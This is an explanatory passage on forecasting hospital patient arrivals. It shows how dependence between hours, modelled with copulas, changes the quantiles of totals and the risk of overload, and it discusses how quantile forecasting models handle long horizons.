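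| Relationship between the hours | 0.9 quantile of the total | Chance of more than 30 in total | Chance that either hour reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always equally busy | 40 | 20% | 20% |
| Independent | 28 | 4% | 36% |
| One busy when the other is quiet | 24 | 0 | 40% |

In the first row, the total is 8, 16 or 40. In the last row, the second hour's quantile level is always one minus the first hour's, so the total is either 12 or 24. When busy hours coincide, a department is more likely to run out of beds over the whole period but less likely to have at least one overloaded hour.

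The time of the first overload also changes. The chance that it happens in the first hour is 20% in every row. The chance that it happens in the second hour is zero if the hours are always equally busy, 16% if they are independent and 20% if they are opposites.

Perez-Diaz and colleagues use copulas to prove the general result that infinitely many joint distributions agree with the same hourly forecasts. A copula is a joint distribution of quantile levels, which describes how often a high level in one hour is followed by a high level in the next. The result follows because any copula can be combined with any set of hourly distributions.

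Adding up hourly quantiles usually gives the wrong quantile for the daily total. Over 24 such hours, the 0.9 quantiles add up to 480 patients, but if the hours are independent, the 0.9 quantile of the daily total is only about 240. The medians add up to 96, less than half the expected total of 202. Means add up correctly however the hours are related, but calculating a mean from quantiles requires an assumption about the tail.

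Assuming that hours are independent isn't safe either, because busy hours tend to follow busy hours. Perez-Diaz and colleagues warn that forecasts that assume independence usually underestimate how long busy runs last. A better option is to estimate the copula from past forecasts, much as Mogliani and Odendahl did when they combined monthly inflation forecasts into annual ones. A model that generates whole paths avoids the problem if the paths are realistic, but it can still forecast badly. Sundial, for example, generates whole paths but has poor coverage.

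The same difficulty arises inside quantile models when a forecast is long. Beyond 1,024 steps, t0-alpha has to use its own forecasts as if they were observations. It extends the history in five ways, one for each quantile level, forecasts five quantiles from each extension, and reduces the 25 results to five. Each extension stays at one quantile level for up to 1,024 steps, like the hours in the table that are always equally busy, although real series move between levels.

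A hospital that needs only the daily total can more simply give the model a history of daily totals and forecast those directly. Similarly, it can forecast the value for each day's busiest hour to get the chance that any hour exceeds a limit. These models need no refitting, so the extra forecasts take little work. But daily data contain far fewer observations than hourly data, and neither forecast shows when the first overload would occur.
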